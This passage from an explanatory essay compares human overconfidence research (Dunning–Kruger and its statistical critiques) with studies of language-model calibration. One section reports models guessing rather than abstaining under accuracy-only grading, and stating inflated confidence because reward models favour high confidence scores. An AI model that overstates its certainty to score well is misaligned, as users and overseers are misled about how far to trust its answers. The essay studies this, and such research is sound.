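However, research on self-enhancement and status is mostly about overplacement, the belief that one is better than others, while studies of language models mostly measure confidence in single answers. Someone alone at a desk who is too sure that absinthe is a precious stone has no one to impress, and may be making a different kind of mistake from someone who overrates their leadership. Motives could therefore matter for overplacement but explain little of the overconfidence that people share with models.

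### Why text prediction rewards calibration

The argument about AI models begins with pretraining, which should make a model's token probabilities calibrated. At each step, developers penalize the model by the *log loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave that token a probability of 90%, and 4.6 if it gave it 1%.

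Suppose that after a certain phrase, the next word is "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time. If the model gives "tea" a probability of *q*, its average loss is

−0.7 ln(*q*) − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*)

The expected loss is lowest, at 0.61, when *q* equals the true frequency of 0.7. It rises to 0.69 if *q* is 0.5 and to 1.39 if *q* is 0.99, so extreme overconfidence greatly increases the loss.

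Kalai and colleagues extended this reasoning to whole responses. Suppose a model gives a total probability of 60% to all the responses it rates above some threshold probability, but those responses make up only 50% of real text. Scaling their probabilities down slightly would reduce the loss. So if training has reached a point where no small adjustment reduces the loss, and the model is flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment, the two totals must match. The proof covers only one threshold, so it guarantees less than a low expected calibration error (ECE) would.

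A calibrated model can still be wrong often. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts that a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Birthdays follow no pattern the model can learn, so the best prediction for an unknown one is to spread the probability over the whole year. But when the model produces text, it has to pick one date. It may write "Her birthday is March 4" as flatly as it writes that Paris is the capital of France. That sentence sounds overconfident, even though the model's token probability for March 4, 1 in 365, was right.

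In 2022, an early test by Kadavath and colleagues found that base models had the calibration that the theory predicts. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns from rewards. These results led many researchers to attribute overconfidence to post-training.

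### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers judge a finished model largely by benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded every answer as right or wrong, and only one gave partial credit for "I don't know".

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess scores 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" scores zero. Guessing is better whenever the chance of being right is above zero, even for someone's birthday, where it is 1 in 365. Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, so that answering scores better on average than "I don't know" only when confidence is above *t*.

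| Points lost for a wrong answer | Confidence at which answering pays | Average score of a guess at 30% confidence | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | above 50% | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | above 75% | −1.8 | 0 |
| 9 | above 90% | −6.0 | 0 |

Students face the same incentive to guess on exams, and some bluff. Kalai and colleagues say language models are always taking a test, whereas people also learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school.

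Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, showed how this incentive could discourage developers from fixing the problem. They gave 4,326 short factual questions to four leading models from late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. As a simple remedy, they then had each model answer every question twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy. Grok 4's accuracy fell from 49% to 36%, so the more careful version would rank lower on a leaderboard based on accuracy. With a point deducted for each error, its score would instead have risen from 0.02 to 0.21.

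The models were also overconfident when Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rules in the prompt. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty for errors rose, but not often enough. When the scoring was equivalent to losing three or nine points per error, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Right-or-wrong grading explains guessing better than it explains inflated confidence. It gives a model no reason to decline to answer when unsure, but it doesn't reward claiming certainty, because "March 4, but I'm only 30% sure" would get the same credit as "definitely March 4".

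Token probabilities are different, because rewarding right answers can inflate them directly. Suppose two answers have a 60% and a 40% chance of being right, and a model gives the first with probability *q* and the second otherwise. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns none, the model's expected score is 0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*), or 0.4 + 0.2*q*, which is highest when *q* is 1. Under log loss, the best value of *q* would be 0.6. A model that learns from right-or-wrong rewards should therefore give the first answer nearly every time, and its token probability for that answer will approach 100% even though the answer is right only 60% of the time.

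### Reward models that favor high confidence

Inflated *stated* confidence may come from another part of post-training. Developers can't write a formula for a good answer, so they often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a human rater would prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If confident answers score higher, the language model will learn to give them.

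Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether stated confidence affects reward models' preferences. They took pairs of responses in which one was known to be better and added a confidence score to each response, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same response differed only in their scores, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even if the response was the worse of its original pair. When the better responses had low scores and the worse ones had high scores, the reward models chose the worse response much more often than they had without scores.

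The researchers also compared language models before and after training on people's preferences. On a set of common-sense questions, the models' confidence scores varied widely before this training and were mostly high after it. The earlier versions had already learned from examples of good responses, so the difference came from preference training rather than post-training in general.

The researchers then changed the suspected cause by training a reward model to prefer high confidence on better responses and low confidence on worse ones. They used it to train two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. These models had lower calibration errors and better discrimination than those trained with the ordinary reward model, at similar or higher accuracy. On math word problems, for example, Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 6.4 points. Models that practiced stating their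 confidence but were trained with the ordinary reward model were worse calibrated than those trained with the corrected one, so practice alone doesn't explain the gains.

A second method left the reward model as it was. The researchers removed the confidence score before the reward model judged the response, then added

2 × (reward − recent average reward) × (confidence − 0.5)

A response that states 90% confidence gains 0.8 points if it is one point better than average and loses 0.8 if it is one point worse. This scoring also improved calibration. Together, these experiments are good evidence that rewards affect how much confidence a model states, though they don't show that rewards are the only cause.

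### What tuning does, and what the chat format does

Instruction-tuned models differ from base models both in their post-training and in the chat format people normally use with them, which has markers separating the user's messages from the assistant's. Earlier studies changed both at once. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated them by testing six open models in three conditions: the base model, the tuned model without the chat format, and the tuned model with it. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects.

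With confidence measured by token probability, ECE in percentage points was:

| Model | Base | Tuned, no chat format | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |
| Average | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

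Tuning added 13.1 points on average, and the chat format added 2.7 more. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points with tuning and 1.1 with the chat format. Every model got worse with each step, but the effect of tuning ranged from about 2 points in Llama 3.1 70B to 32 in Gemma 3 4B. If post-training causes overconfidence, its details seem to matter a lot. These were finished models from three developers, so the experiment can't show which details matter.

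The researchers next tested whether models are more confident in answers that seem to be their own. They showed each tuned model a question with one of its four options given as the answer, and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. The answer appeared either in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it, or in the user's. They repeated this for all four options and measured confidence in three ways.

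Models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. The difference was 15.8 points on P(True), the true-or-false measure, 18.1 points when they wrote a percentage, and 26.8 points when they chose a label from "very low" to "very high". The effect varied widely between models. For written percentages, it was 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 in Qwen3 30B. GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model tested, showed increases of 8, 11 and 22 points on the three measures. The effect also appeared on math problems, questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU questions without answer options.

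Since only one of the four options can be right, a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The total averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on the measure, when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user. The models were therefore overconfident in both cases, but more so when the answers appeared as their own.

Chatbots often agree too readily with users, which researchers call *sycophancy*. If sycophancy had been the main influence here, the model should have been more confident in the user's answers than in its own, but it was less confident. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct, since it would otherwise have given a different one.

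This explanation is close to the dual-burden account, in which people assume they were right because they gave the answer that seemed best to them. If the explanation is correct, people may share an effect found in tuned models. But these models hadn't chosen the answers. The researchers had put each option, including the three wrong ones, in the assistant's message, so the models were responding to the assistant label rather than to any memory of working out the answer.

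Training could explain why a model would respond to that label. Post-training examples mostly show the assistant giving good answers, so a model may learn that text in the assistant's message is usually right. The wording of the prompts could also have contributed to the effect, because they differed in more than where the answer appeared. In the percentage test, for example, one version asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

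### Copying how people express confidence

Models may also inherit overconfidence from human-written text. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Xiong and colleagues, who found that the confidence models state tends to be too high and suggested that models imitate how people express confidence.

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) found evidence consistent with different mechanisms. They asked Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to answer science questions while playing different people, such as an expert or a layperson, and to estimate how well they would do. The models were more confident as experts than as laypeople, although their accuracy was similar. Their confidence also followed demographic stereotypes. For example, they were less confident when playing a woman than when playing someone of another gender, and more confident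 when playing an Asian person than when playing someone of another race.

The questions and the model's knowledge stayed the same, so the differences must have come from what the model had learned about how such people perform or talk. But playing a role is an unusual task. A model can reasonably predict that a layperson will do badly on graduate-level physics, and its mistake is to then answer with all of its own knowledge. The experiment shows that associations in human text can set a model's stated confidence, but not that they do so when the model isn't playing a role.

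The results without roles are also consistent with copying. When GPT-4o gave each answer together with its confidence, it got 95% of high-school biology questions right, with an ECE of 3 points. On expert-level physics it got 43% right, with an ECE of 43 points. If nearly all of that calibration error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence in physics was still about 87%, even though it got most of the questions wrong. The models' confidence responded less to difficulty than people's did, which Xu and colleagues took as a sign of a different mechanism. The same mechanism working less well could also explain this, so it is only a hint.

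### Do raters do to models what audiences do to people?

The contrast between human motives and AI training looks weaker when we also consider the people who judge the answers. Anderson and colleagues found that groups give status to people who seem sure of themselves. Raters may likewise prefer confident answers, and a reward model then passes that preference on to the AI model. In both cases, someone who can't easily check the facts uses confidence as a sign of competence, and so rewards overconfidence.

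This would be a shared cause, but not a shared mechanism. If shoppers pay more for red apples, one grower may breed a redder variety while another dyes the fruit. Similarly, even if audiences reward people for confidence and raters reward models for it, people and models could arrive at "90%" by completely different steps.

One apparent difference is that people want status, while training can change a model whether or not it wants status. In the last two of Anderson and colleagues' studies, increasing people's desire for status increased their overconfidence, which supports this contrast. But people can also pick up habits because others reward them, without aiming for the reward. Someone who gets attention in meetings whenever they sound certain may come to sound certain more often, which is closer to what happens to a model in post-training.

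The evidence about raters is also less direct than the evidence about audiences. Leng and colleagues showed that *reward models* prefer high confidence scores, but noted that the data used to train them generally contain no such scores. The reward models therefore can't have learned this preference from raters who favored responses marked "Confidence: 9". They may treat a high number as a sign of a good response, or they may have generalized from raters' taste for confident wording. Raters would be equivalent to a human audience only if the preference came from that taste.

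### Overconfidence before post-training

If post-training were the whole cause, base models should be well calibrated however researchers measure their confidence. They aren't. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked base models directly about each of the four options. Averaged over the six models, ECE in percentage points was:

| Measure of confidence | Base | Tuned, no chat format | Tuned, chat format |
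|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 6 | 19 | 22 |
| P(True) | 10 | 27 | 29 |
| Verbal label | 34 | 45 | 50 |
| Written percentage | 39 | 55 | 61 |

Tuned models did worse than base models on every measure. But for written percentages, the base models' average error was already 39 points, ranging from 17 in Llama 3.1 70B to 52 in Gemma 3 27B. A model that wrote "64%" next to every option would also have an error of 39 points, since only a quarter of the options are right.

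The log loss helps explain how a base model can assign accurate probabilities to tokens but state inaccurate percentages for its confidence. It trains a model to predict the next token, and after the words "my confidence is", the next token is whatever number a writer would put there. A base model could predict those numbers perfectly without any of them matching its own chance of being right. So the different-mechanism explanation can still account for the base models' errors, but it has to include imitation during pretraining as well as rewards afterward.

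This argument is more convincing if base models have information that their written percentages don't express, as the base version of Llama 3.1 70B apparently does. Its error was 2.7 points on P(True) and 17 on written percentages. Its Brier score on P(True), the average squared difference between confidence and the truth, was 0.10. Lower is better, and giving every option 25% would score 0.19. The model could tell right options from wrong ones fairly well, but much of that information was lost when it wrote a number. The dual-burden account describes a different problem, in which a person lacks the knowledge to notice a mistake.

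The two Gemma base models are weaker evidence for the argument. Their errors on P(True) were only 2 and 4 points, but their Brier scores were 0.19 and 0.18, hardly better than giving every option 25%. They were calibrated only because they barely distinguished between the options. The models may have written bad percentages because they copied human habits, or because they had little information to express.

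The training causes also explain the level of overconfidence better than its slope. Rewards for confident answers, or a habit of writing "90%", could make a model too confident everywhere, but neither specifically targets the tasks it does badly. The slope doesn't require such targeting, because a model that always writes "90%" will overestimate itself most where it performs worst, as will a person who is about equally confident in every answer.

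## The case that the pattern is statistical

Confidence doesn't have to be the same for every answer to produce the Dunning–Kruger pattern. It only has to rise more slowly than accuracy does. Suppose that people's confidence, or their guess at their own score, follows a straight line on average:

conf = *a* + *b* × acc

Here *a* is the guess of someone who gets everything wrong, and *b* is how much the guess rises for each extra point of accuracy. Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives the overconfidence gap:

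gap = *a* − (1 − *b*) × acc

If *b* is 1, everyone overestimates by the same amount, but if it is below 1, weaker performers overestimate themselves more. Supporters of the statistical explanation argue that ordinary features of the data can make *b* less than 1 even if weak performers judge themselves as well as anyone else does. The same arithmetic applies to students' scores and language models' scores.

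### An example in which nobody lacks insight

In a hypothetical large class, test scores average 50 out of 100, and the students' guesses at their own scores average 60. Scores and guesses both have a standard deviation of 20, and they correlate at 0.3. When two measures have the same standard deviation, the slope of the best-fitting line equals their correlation, so *b* is 0.3 and *a* is 60 − 0.3 × 50, or 45.

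If the scores follow a bell curve, the class looks like this:

| Group | Average score | Average guess | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 24.6 | 52.4 | +27.8 |
| Whole class | 50.0 | 60.0 | +10.0 |
| Top quarter | 75.4 | 67.6 | −7.8 |

The weakest students overestimate themselves by 28 points and the strongest underestimate themselves by 8, much like what Kruger and Dunning found. But nobody in this class has better insight than anyone else, because all the guesses follow the same line with the same amount of scatter.

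Joachim Krueger (not Justin Kruger) and Ross Mueller made this argument in 2002. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) recounts that they combined two known facts: most people rate themselves above average, and self-estimates rise less steeply than performance (regression). Krueger and Mueller replicated the effect and found that none of the abilities they tested as possible causes accounted for it. When they statistically removed either the general optimism or the regression, the errors at the top and bottom were no longer lopsided.

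Phillip Ackerman and colleagues made a similar point the same year with 500 simulated people. Their simulation appears in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained*, an online critique of the dual-burden account. Each simulated person had random scores for knowledge and self-rated knowledge, which correlated at only 0.19. The bottom quarter averaged 1.22 standard deviations below the mean in knowledge but only 0.21 below it in self-rating. The top quarter averaged 1.36 above the mean in knowledge but only 0.27 above it in self-rating. Low scorers therefore appeared to overestimate themselves and high scorers to underestimate themselves, even though the simulation did not model metacognition.

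The simulated errors were about the same size for the weakest and strongest performers, but in Kruger and Dunning's studies the weakest performers' errors were usually much larger. The *noise-plus-bias account* explains the difference. *Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) credits the idea to Katherine Burson and colleagues. On this account, people are generally unsure how well they have done, so their estimates lean toward some default. An optimistic default is far too high for weak performers and about right for strong ones.

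The pattern reverses if the default is pessimistic. Suppose the students' guesses average 40 instead of 60, and nothing else changes. The bottom quarter now overestimates by 8 points, while the top quarter underestimates by 28. The top students now seem to have the least insight into their own performance, although they know as much about themselves as before.

### When one test does two jobs

Luck makes the pattern stronger. A student who knows most of the material may land in the bottom quarter if the questions happen to cover the one chapter she skipped. If she guesses that she got her usual score, she will seem overconfident. Her bad luck both puts her in the low group and lowers the score that researchers subtract from her guess. This is a form of regression to the mean, in which people chosen for an extreme value on one noisy measure are, on average, less extreme on another.

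Researchers can avoid using the same score twice by ranking people on one test and calculating their errors on another. Suppose the imaginary class takes a second test of the same kind, which correlates at 0.7 with the first. The students' guesses about the first test correlate at 0.3 with both, because they reflect general ability rather than luck on the day. The bottom quarter on the second test averages 32 on the first and guesses 52, so the gap shrinks from 28 points to 20. The top quarter averages 68 and guesses 68, so its gap shrinks from −8 to about zero.

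The correction removes only part of the pattern, even though the example contains no differences in self-insight. This matters because defenders of the dual-burden account often point out that the pattern survives such corrections.

Dunning told Nautilus that standard corrections for regression to the mean dampen the effect "only a little". In his 2022 reply to critics, he cited a study by Feld, Sauermann and de Grip (2017), who asked economics students to estimate their performance on an exam but sorted them by their grades in earlier courses. The pattern was somewhat smaller but still clear. Dunning and his colleagues had also corrected some of their own data for unreliable test scores, and the pattern remained.

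His critics agree that it remains. In *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, McIntosh and Della Sala (2022) replied that regression happens between any two measures that don't correlate perfectly, even if both are exact. They used height and weight as an example. The shortest people in a group are, on average, closer to the middle in weight than in height, and a better tape measure wouldn't change that. Correcting for luck on the test therefore addresses one source of regression but not the other, which is the weak correlation between performance and self-estimates.

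*The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained* draws the same distinction. A score of 60% may be a poor measure of a student's ability, but it is exactly the share of questions the student got right. When we ask how well students judge their score on that particular test, there is no luck to correct for, and the low scorers really did overestimate. So the survival of the pattern shows that the errors are real, but it doesn't show whether weak performers have any special lack of insight.

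### Overconfident and underconfident in the same data

The argument also applies to confidence in single answers and to the hard–easy effect. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) started from a contradiction between two lines of research. Researchers found underconfidence when they began with the true probability of an event and looked at the probabilities people stated, but overconfidence when they began with the stated probabilities and checked how often people were right.

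Erev and colleagues showed that both results can come from a single set of judgments, if people's stated probabilities contain random error. A made-up set of 300 answers shows how. Each row groups answers by their actual chance of being right, and each column by the confidence that the person stated:

| Actual chance of being right | Stated 50% | Stated 70% | Stated 90% | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
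| 50% | 60 answers | 30 | 10 | 60% |
| 70% | 30 | 40 | 30 | 70% |
| 90% | 10 | 30 | 60 | 80% |
| **Share right** | 60% | 70% | 80% | |

In the rows, the person is overconfident by 10 points on the hard questions and underconfident by 10 on the easy ones, which is the hard–easy effect. In the columns, the answers given with 90% confidence are right only 80% of the time, so the person seems overconfident when they feel surest. Yet average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the overall level of overconfidence is zero.

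A researcher who used only the hard questions, or looked only at the most confident answers, would conclude that this person was overconfident, so such results call for caution. But random error that is too high as often as it is too low can't make average confidence exceed average accuracy over the whole set of questions. For that to happen, something else has to raise confidence, or the researcher has to choose questions that are harder than they look.

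Harvey (1997) objected that psychologists who explain overconfidence as random error seem to mean something different by "overconfidence" than other researchers did. In the error models, people have an underlying judgment and make random errors when they turn it into a number. They are overconfident only if the underlying judgment is too high. This distinction may not help someone relying on the number much. If a doctor is right 80% of the time when she says she is 90% sure, her patients will be misled about their chances, whether she is biased or just picks numbers inconsistently.

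### What the ends of the scale can do

Magnus and Peresetsky attribute the pattern to the limits of the scale. A student who usually scores 95 out of 100 can overestimate their score by at most 5 points but can underestimate it by far more. Near the bottom of the scale, almost all the room for error is in overestimating.

They tested this idea on 665 second-year students who took a statistics exam in Moscow between 2016 and 2019. After the first half, students predicted their grade for the whole exam and earned a bonus point if they were within three points. In the model, a student's prediction is the actual grade plus a random error. If the sum falls outside the scale, the student predicts a grade slightly inside it, since hardly anyone predicts 0 or 100.

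Magnus and Peresetsky found that the model could reproduce the curve in the students' predictions almost perfectly, and concluded that the effect "does not reflect human nature". However, the close match required random errors with a standard deviation of 29.6 points, while the differences between the students' predictions and their grades had a standard deviation of only 13.0. When the researchers fitted the model in the usual way, by choosing the values that made the individual predictions most likely, the errors had a standard deviation of 12.7. The resulting curve was close to the data for low grades but not for high grades, which few students received.

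The average overestimate depends heavily on the size of the errors. In the simplest version of the model, where predictions stop exactly at 0 and 100, a student who scores 20 overestimates by only about 0.3 points on average if the errors have a standard deviation of 12.5 points, and by about 4.5 points if the standard deviation is 30. The ends of the scale matter for students who score near them, but most of these students did not score near either end.

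Limits alone also can't push a weak performer's average guess past the middle of the scale. Even with extremely large errors, about half of the guesses would pile up at each end, and the average would be near 50. As long as the limits work the same way at both ends, someone at the 12th percentile will place themselves below the 50th on average. But in all four of Kruger and Dunning's tests, the bottom quarter placed themselves above the 50th. Explaining that result requires an optimistic default. Magnus and Peresetsky's model has none, because they subtracted each year's average gap before fitting it, so it can explain how overconfidence changes with performance but not its average level.

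### Are weak performers worse at judging themselves?

The dual-burden account could still be right. But the Dunning–Kruger pattern would appear with or without a dual burden, so researchers need a direct measure of self-insight to test the account. A single guess at a total score isn't enough, because someone can guess correctly by luck.

McIntosh and colleagues tested 151 students and graduates, mostly from the University of Edinburgh, on puzzles that showed a grid of shapes with one piece missing. They published their plan in advance, as a Registered Report. Participants chose between two pieces, with the grid on screen for at most 17 seconds. They attempted 48 puzzles that measured their skill, then 90 more on which they also rated their confidence from 1 ("very uncertain") to 4 ("very certain"). At the end, they estimated their rank among 100 Edinburgh students and their performance on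 a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 100 (perfection).

Performance in the two blocks correlated at 0.73, and the Dunning–Kruger pattern remained when people were ranked on the first block and their errors were measured on the second. More skilled people tended to overestimate their rank less (a correlation of −0.53) and their score less (−0.42).

The confidence ratings allowed a closer look. In signal detection theory, *d′* measures how well someone's choices track the right answer. A person who picks the left-hand piece 84% of the time when it is right, and 16% of the time when it is wrong, has a d′ of about 2. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0. *Meta-d′* puts the person's confidence on the same scale, in two steps:

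1. The researchers measure how well the person's confidence ratings separate their right answers from their wrong ones.
2. They calculate what d′ an ideal self-judge, whose confidence used all the evidence behind each choice, would need to separate them that well.

If someone has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.4, their metacognitive efficiency is 0.7, so their confidence ratings reflected only 70% of the evidence available for the choice.

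Low skill limits meta-d′, even in people who judge their own answers as well as possible. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the extreme case of someone who answers at random. About half of their answers to two-option questions will be right by luck, so they couldn't tell these from the wrong ones by introspection.

In McIntosh and colleagues' data, meta-d′ correlated at 0.66 with d′, so weaker performers were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But efficiency had no clear relationship with performance (−0.13, with an uncertainty range that included zero). The weaker performers had less evidence but used it equally well. They were also less confident than the stronger performers, even after the researchers adjusted for how often each person was right.

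These results fit poorly with the dual-burden account. People at every skill level gave similarly low ratings to their wrong answers, below 2.5 out of 4 on average, but strong performers were much more confident in their right answers than weak performers were. Kruger and Dunning had argued that weak performers fail to notice their mistakes, but here their problem was doubting answers they had got right.

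The weakest performers might still be called overconfident, since they did barely better than chance but gave an average rating of 2.3, near the middle of the scale. McIntosh and colleagues reject this interpretation because strong performers gave about the same rating when they got a puzzle wrong, so 2.3 may just be how people express being unsure. The scale can't show which interpretation is correct, because a rating of 2 doesn't correspond to a particular probability of being right. A study that asked for percentages could compare confidence with accuracy directly.

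McIntosh and colleagues then used a path analysis, which splits the link between two measures into the parts that run through other measures. The link between skill and overestimation of rank was −0.54, the sum of −0.69 through performance on the test and +0.15 through the measures of metacognition. Differences in metacognition therefore made the pattern slightly weaker. Results for the estimated scores were similar once the researchers dropped the paths that added nothing. They concluded that their data "refute the dual-burden account".

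The path through performance is less informative than its size suggests. Overestimation is the estimate minus performance, so better performance automatically reduces it unless estimates rise by as much. The analysis shows that differences in metacognitive sensitivity didn't produce the pattern in these puzzles, but it doesn't explain why people's estimates didn't rise as much as their performance.

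### Dunning's answer

In the Nautilus interview, Dunning discussed a study that closely matches this one, though he didn't name it. He called its data "beautiful support" for the original theory. He said that before the researchers statistically separated the ability to judge a performance from the ability to perform, the high performers were better judges because expertise helped with both. The 1999 paper had proposed this link, and Dunning said that "in real life, there is no separation" between the two abilities.

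He has a point, because his theory proposes a connection between sensitivity and performance, and dividing one by the other removes it. McIntosh and colleagues accept that their results partly support this version of the theory but find it uninteresting, because anyone with too little information to answer correctly will also have too little to know which answers are correct. They also read the 1999 paper as making the stronger claim that the same *skills* produce and evaluate an answer. If that were true, efficiency should rise with performance too.

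But under the dual-burden account, lower sensitivity also causes the overestimation, and Dunning's answer doesn't address the evidence against this. Someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones might doubt all of them just as easily as believe them.

The large study by Jansen and colleagues, which Dunning cites in his favor, supports him less than it first seems to. According to McIntosh and Della Sala, assuming that weak performers are worse at judging their answers improved the model's fit only slightly and mattered only at the extreme ends of the ability range. When Jansen and colleagues plotted their results by quartile, as Kruger and Dunning had, the models with and without the assumption were indistinguishable.

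Dunning also points to evidence that doesn't depend on ranking people. In a class of 95 medical students learning CPR, 36 failed their assessment, but only three of them realized it. After seeing a video of their performance, 17 did. The other 19 may well have lacked the knowledge to recognize their mistakes. But if nearly everyone in the class assumed they had passed, the noise-plus-bias account would predict the same result before the video. To tell the accounts apart, we would need to know how many of the students who passed thought they had failed.

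McIntosh and Della Sala consider some of the other evidence circular. Dunning cites a survey in which about a third of 1,300 Americans claimed to know as much as doctors and scientists about the causes of autism. This group endorsed many myths about autism and also knew the least about it. McIntosh and Della Sala reply that the researchers have measured the same thing twice if the knowledge test includes some of the same myths.

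### Sorting people by what they expect

Dawson and de Meza (2026) go further in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, arguing that the Dunning–Kruger pattern is backward. In their theory, overconfidence signals ability. The University of Bath, where Dawson works, summarized their statistical result as showing that the most able people tend to be the most overconfident.

Dawson and de Meza explain their method in an article for general readers, *Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life* (2026). Sorting people by test score puts unlucky people in the bottom group. Sorting them by how well they expected to do avoids this, because luck on the test then averages out within each group. Dawson and de Meza built on this idea with a method that treats randomness in scores and in predictions equally, and applied it to data from several thousand people in one of the largest replications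 of Kruger and Dunning's experiments. People with high expectations performed better, but they also overestimated themselves more.

Sorting by expectations has its own bias, which is why the second step matters. In the imaginary class, the quarter of students with the highest guesses expect 85 and score 58, while the quarter with the lowest guesses expect 35 and score 42. The choice of groups decides who looks overconfident:

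| Grouping | Gap in the low group | Gap in the high group |
|---|---|---|
| By score on the test | +28 | −8 |
| By score on a separate test | +20 | 0 |
| By the student's own guess | −8 | +28 |
| By the average of score and guess | +10 | +10 |

The last row shows one simple way to treat scores and guesses alike, which may not be the method Dawson and de Meza used. By this measure, everyone in this class is equally overconfident. The high group would come out more overconfident only if guesses were more spread out than scores.

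The reversal therefore depends on how much of the randomness is in the scores and how much is in the predictions. To find out, researchers would have to measure both more than once for each person. Bad luck on a test is weak evidence about a person's self-knowledge, but a prediction that is 27 points too high is a mistaken belief, even if the same person would have guessed lower on another day. Feld and colleagues and McIntosh and colleagues corrected only for luck in the scores, and both teams still found the usual pattern.

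Dawson and de Meza's theory concerns the level of overconfidence as well as its slope. They start from the biologist Robert Trivers's idea that people deceive themselves to deceive others better, because someone who believes their own boasts won't give themselves away by looking nervous. But if everyone exaggerates, it isn't obvious why anyone would believe a confident person. Dawson and de Meza answer with the example of the peacock's tail, which is so heavy that only a healthy bird can carry it.

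High self-belief also does harm, they argue, but less to capable people. A novice who believes he is a superb driver is likely to crash, while a near-expert with the same belief will probably be fine. Capable people also gain more from confidence, because it may get someone a job, but ability determines how far they go in it. So capable people can risk being more overconfident, and others learn to discount what people believe about themselves. As de Meza says in the University of Bath's *Why evolution made us overconfident*, "unless you are overconfident, you will be underestimated".

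If the signaling theory is right, it strengthens the case that AI models and people become overconfident through different mechanisms, but the evidence for it is indirect. The theory predicts that overconfidence should rise with ability, but other causes could have the same effect. For example, Dunning's finding that experts are more confident than novices when they are wrong might only mean that experts are used to being right.

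### Why the line is so flat

Dunning has long complained that calling the pattern regression to the mean is "merely relabeling it". In a 2011 chapter excerpted in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained*, he asked, "Why is the relation so regressive?" In the formula's terms, he was asking why *b* is so low.

Noise in people's self-estimates is not a full answer. Suppose that a student whose real level is 25 makes guesses that vary between 5 and 45 but average 25. Her guesses are very noisy, but she doesn't overestimate herself on average. If every student guessed this way, and researchers ranked them on a separate test, *b* would be 1 and the pattern would vanish. Magnus and Peresetsky make a related point when they warn against confusing an imperfect correlation with regression to the mean. The slope is

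*b* = correlation × (standard deviation of guesses ÷ standard deviation of scores)

If the correlation is 0.5 and the guesses are twice as spread out as the scores, the slope *b* is 1. For the line to be flat, people's guesses have to be both noisy and pulled toward a default.

Magnus and Peresetsky's data contain an example of this, which they removed before fitting their model. In the four years of the study, the average grade was 41.8, 33.3, 41.2 and 43.0, and the average prediction was 39.0, 38.5, 37.5 and 39.3. Grades varied by almost 10 points and predictions by less than 2, so the students were overconfident in the one bad year, 2017, and underconfident in the other three. Individual luck can't explain this, because each average covers at least 144 students. Four years isn't many, and the students had seen only half of the exam when they predicted their grades, but as a group they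 seem to have hardly noticed that the 2017 exam was going worse.

Leaning toward a default can be sensible. If you have little idea how you did on a test, and most people score about 50, then 50 is a good guess. Moore and Healy built their theory of overconfidence on this kind of reasoning. After an unexpectedly hard test, people lower their estimate of their own score, but not far enough, because they are unsure how badly it went. They know even less about how others did, so they lower their estimates of other people's scores by even less. They therefore overestimate their own scores and believe they did worse than average.

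This would explain a flat line without any special failure in weak performers. But it describes how people form a judgment from limited evidence, which a different kind of mind might do differently, so it isn't purely statistical. It also doesn't explain why the default would be too high. A sensible default would match the typical score, and overestimates and underestimates would then roughly cancel out.

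The default isn't always too high. McIntosh and colleagues' participants slightly overestimated their rank, putting themselves at the 58th percentile on average when the true average has to be about 50. But they greatly underestimated their score, putting it at 62 on a scale from chance to a perfect score when it was really 78. The researchers suggest that participants hadn't fully accounted for how much they had improved with practice. The noise-plus-bias account takes the default as given, so something else has to explain its level, such as self-image, status or experience with similar tasks.

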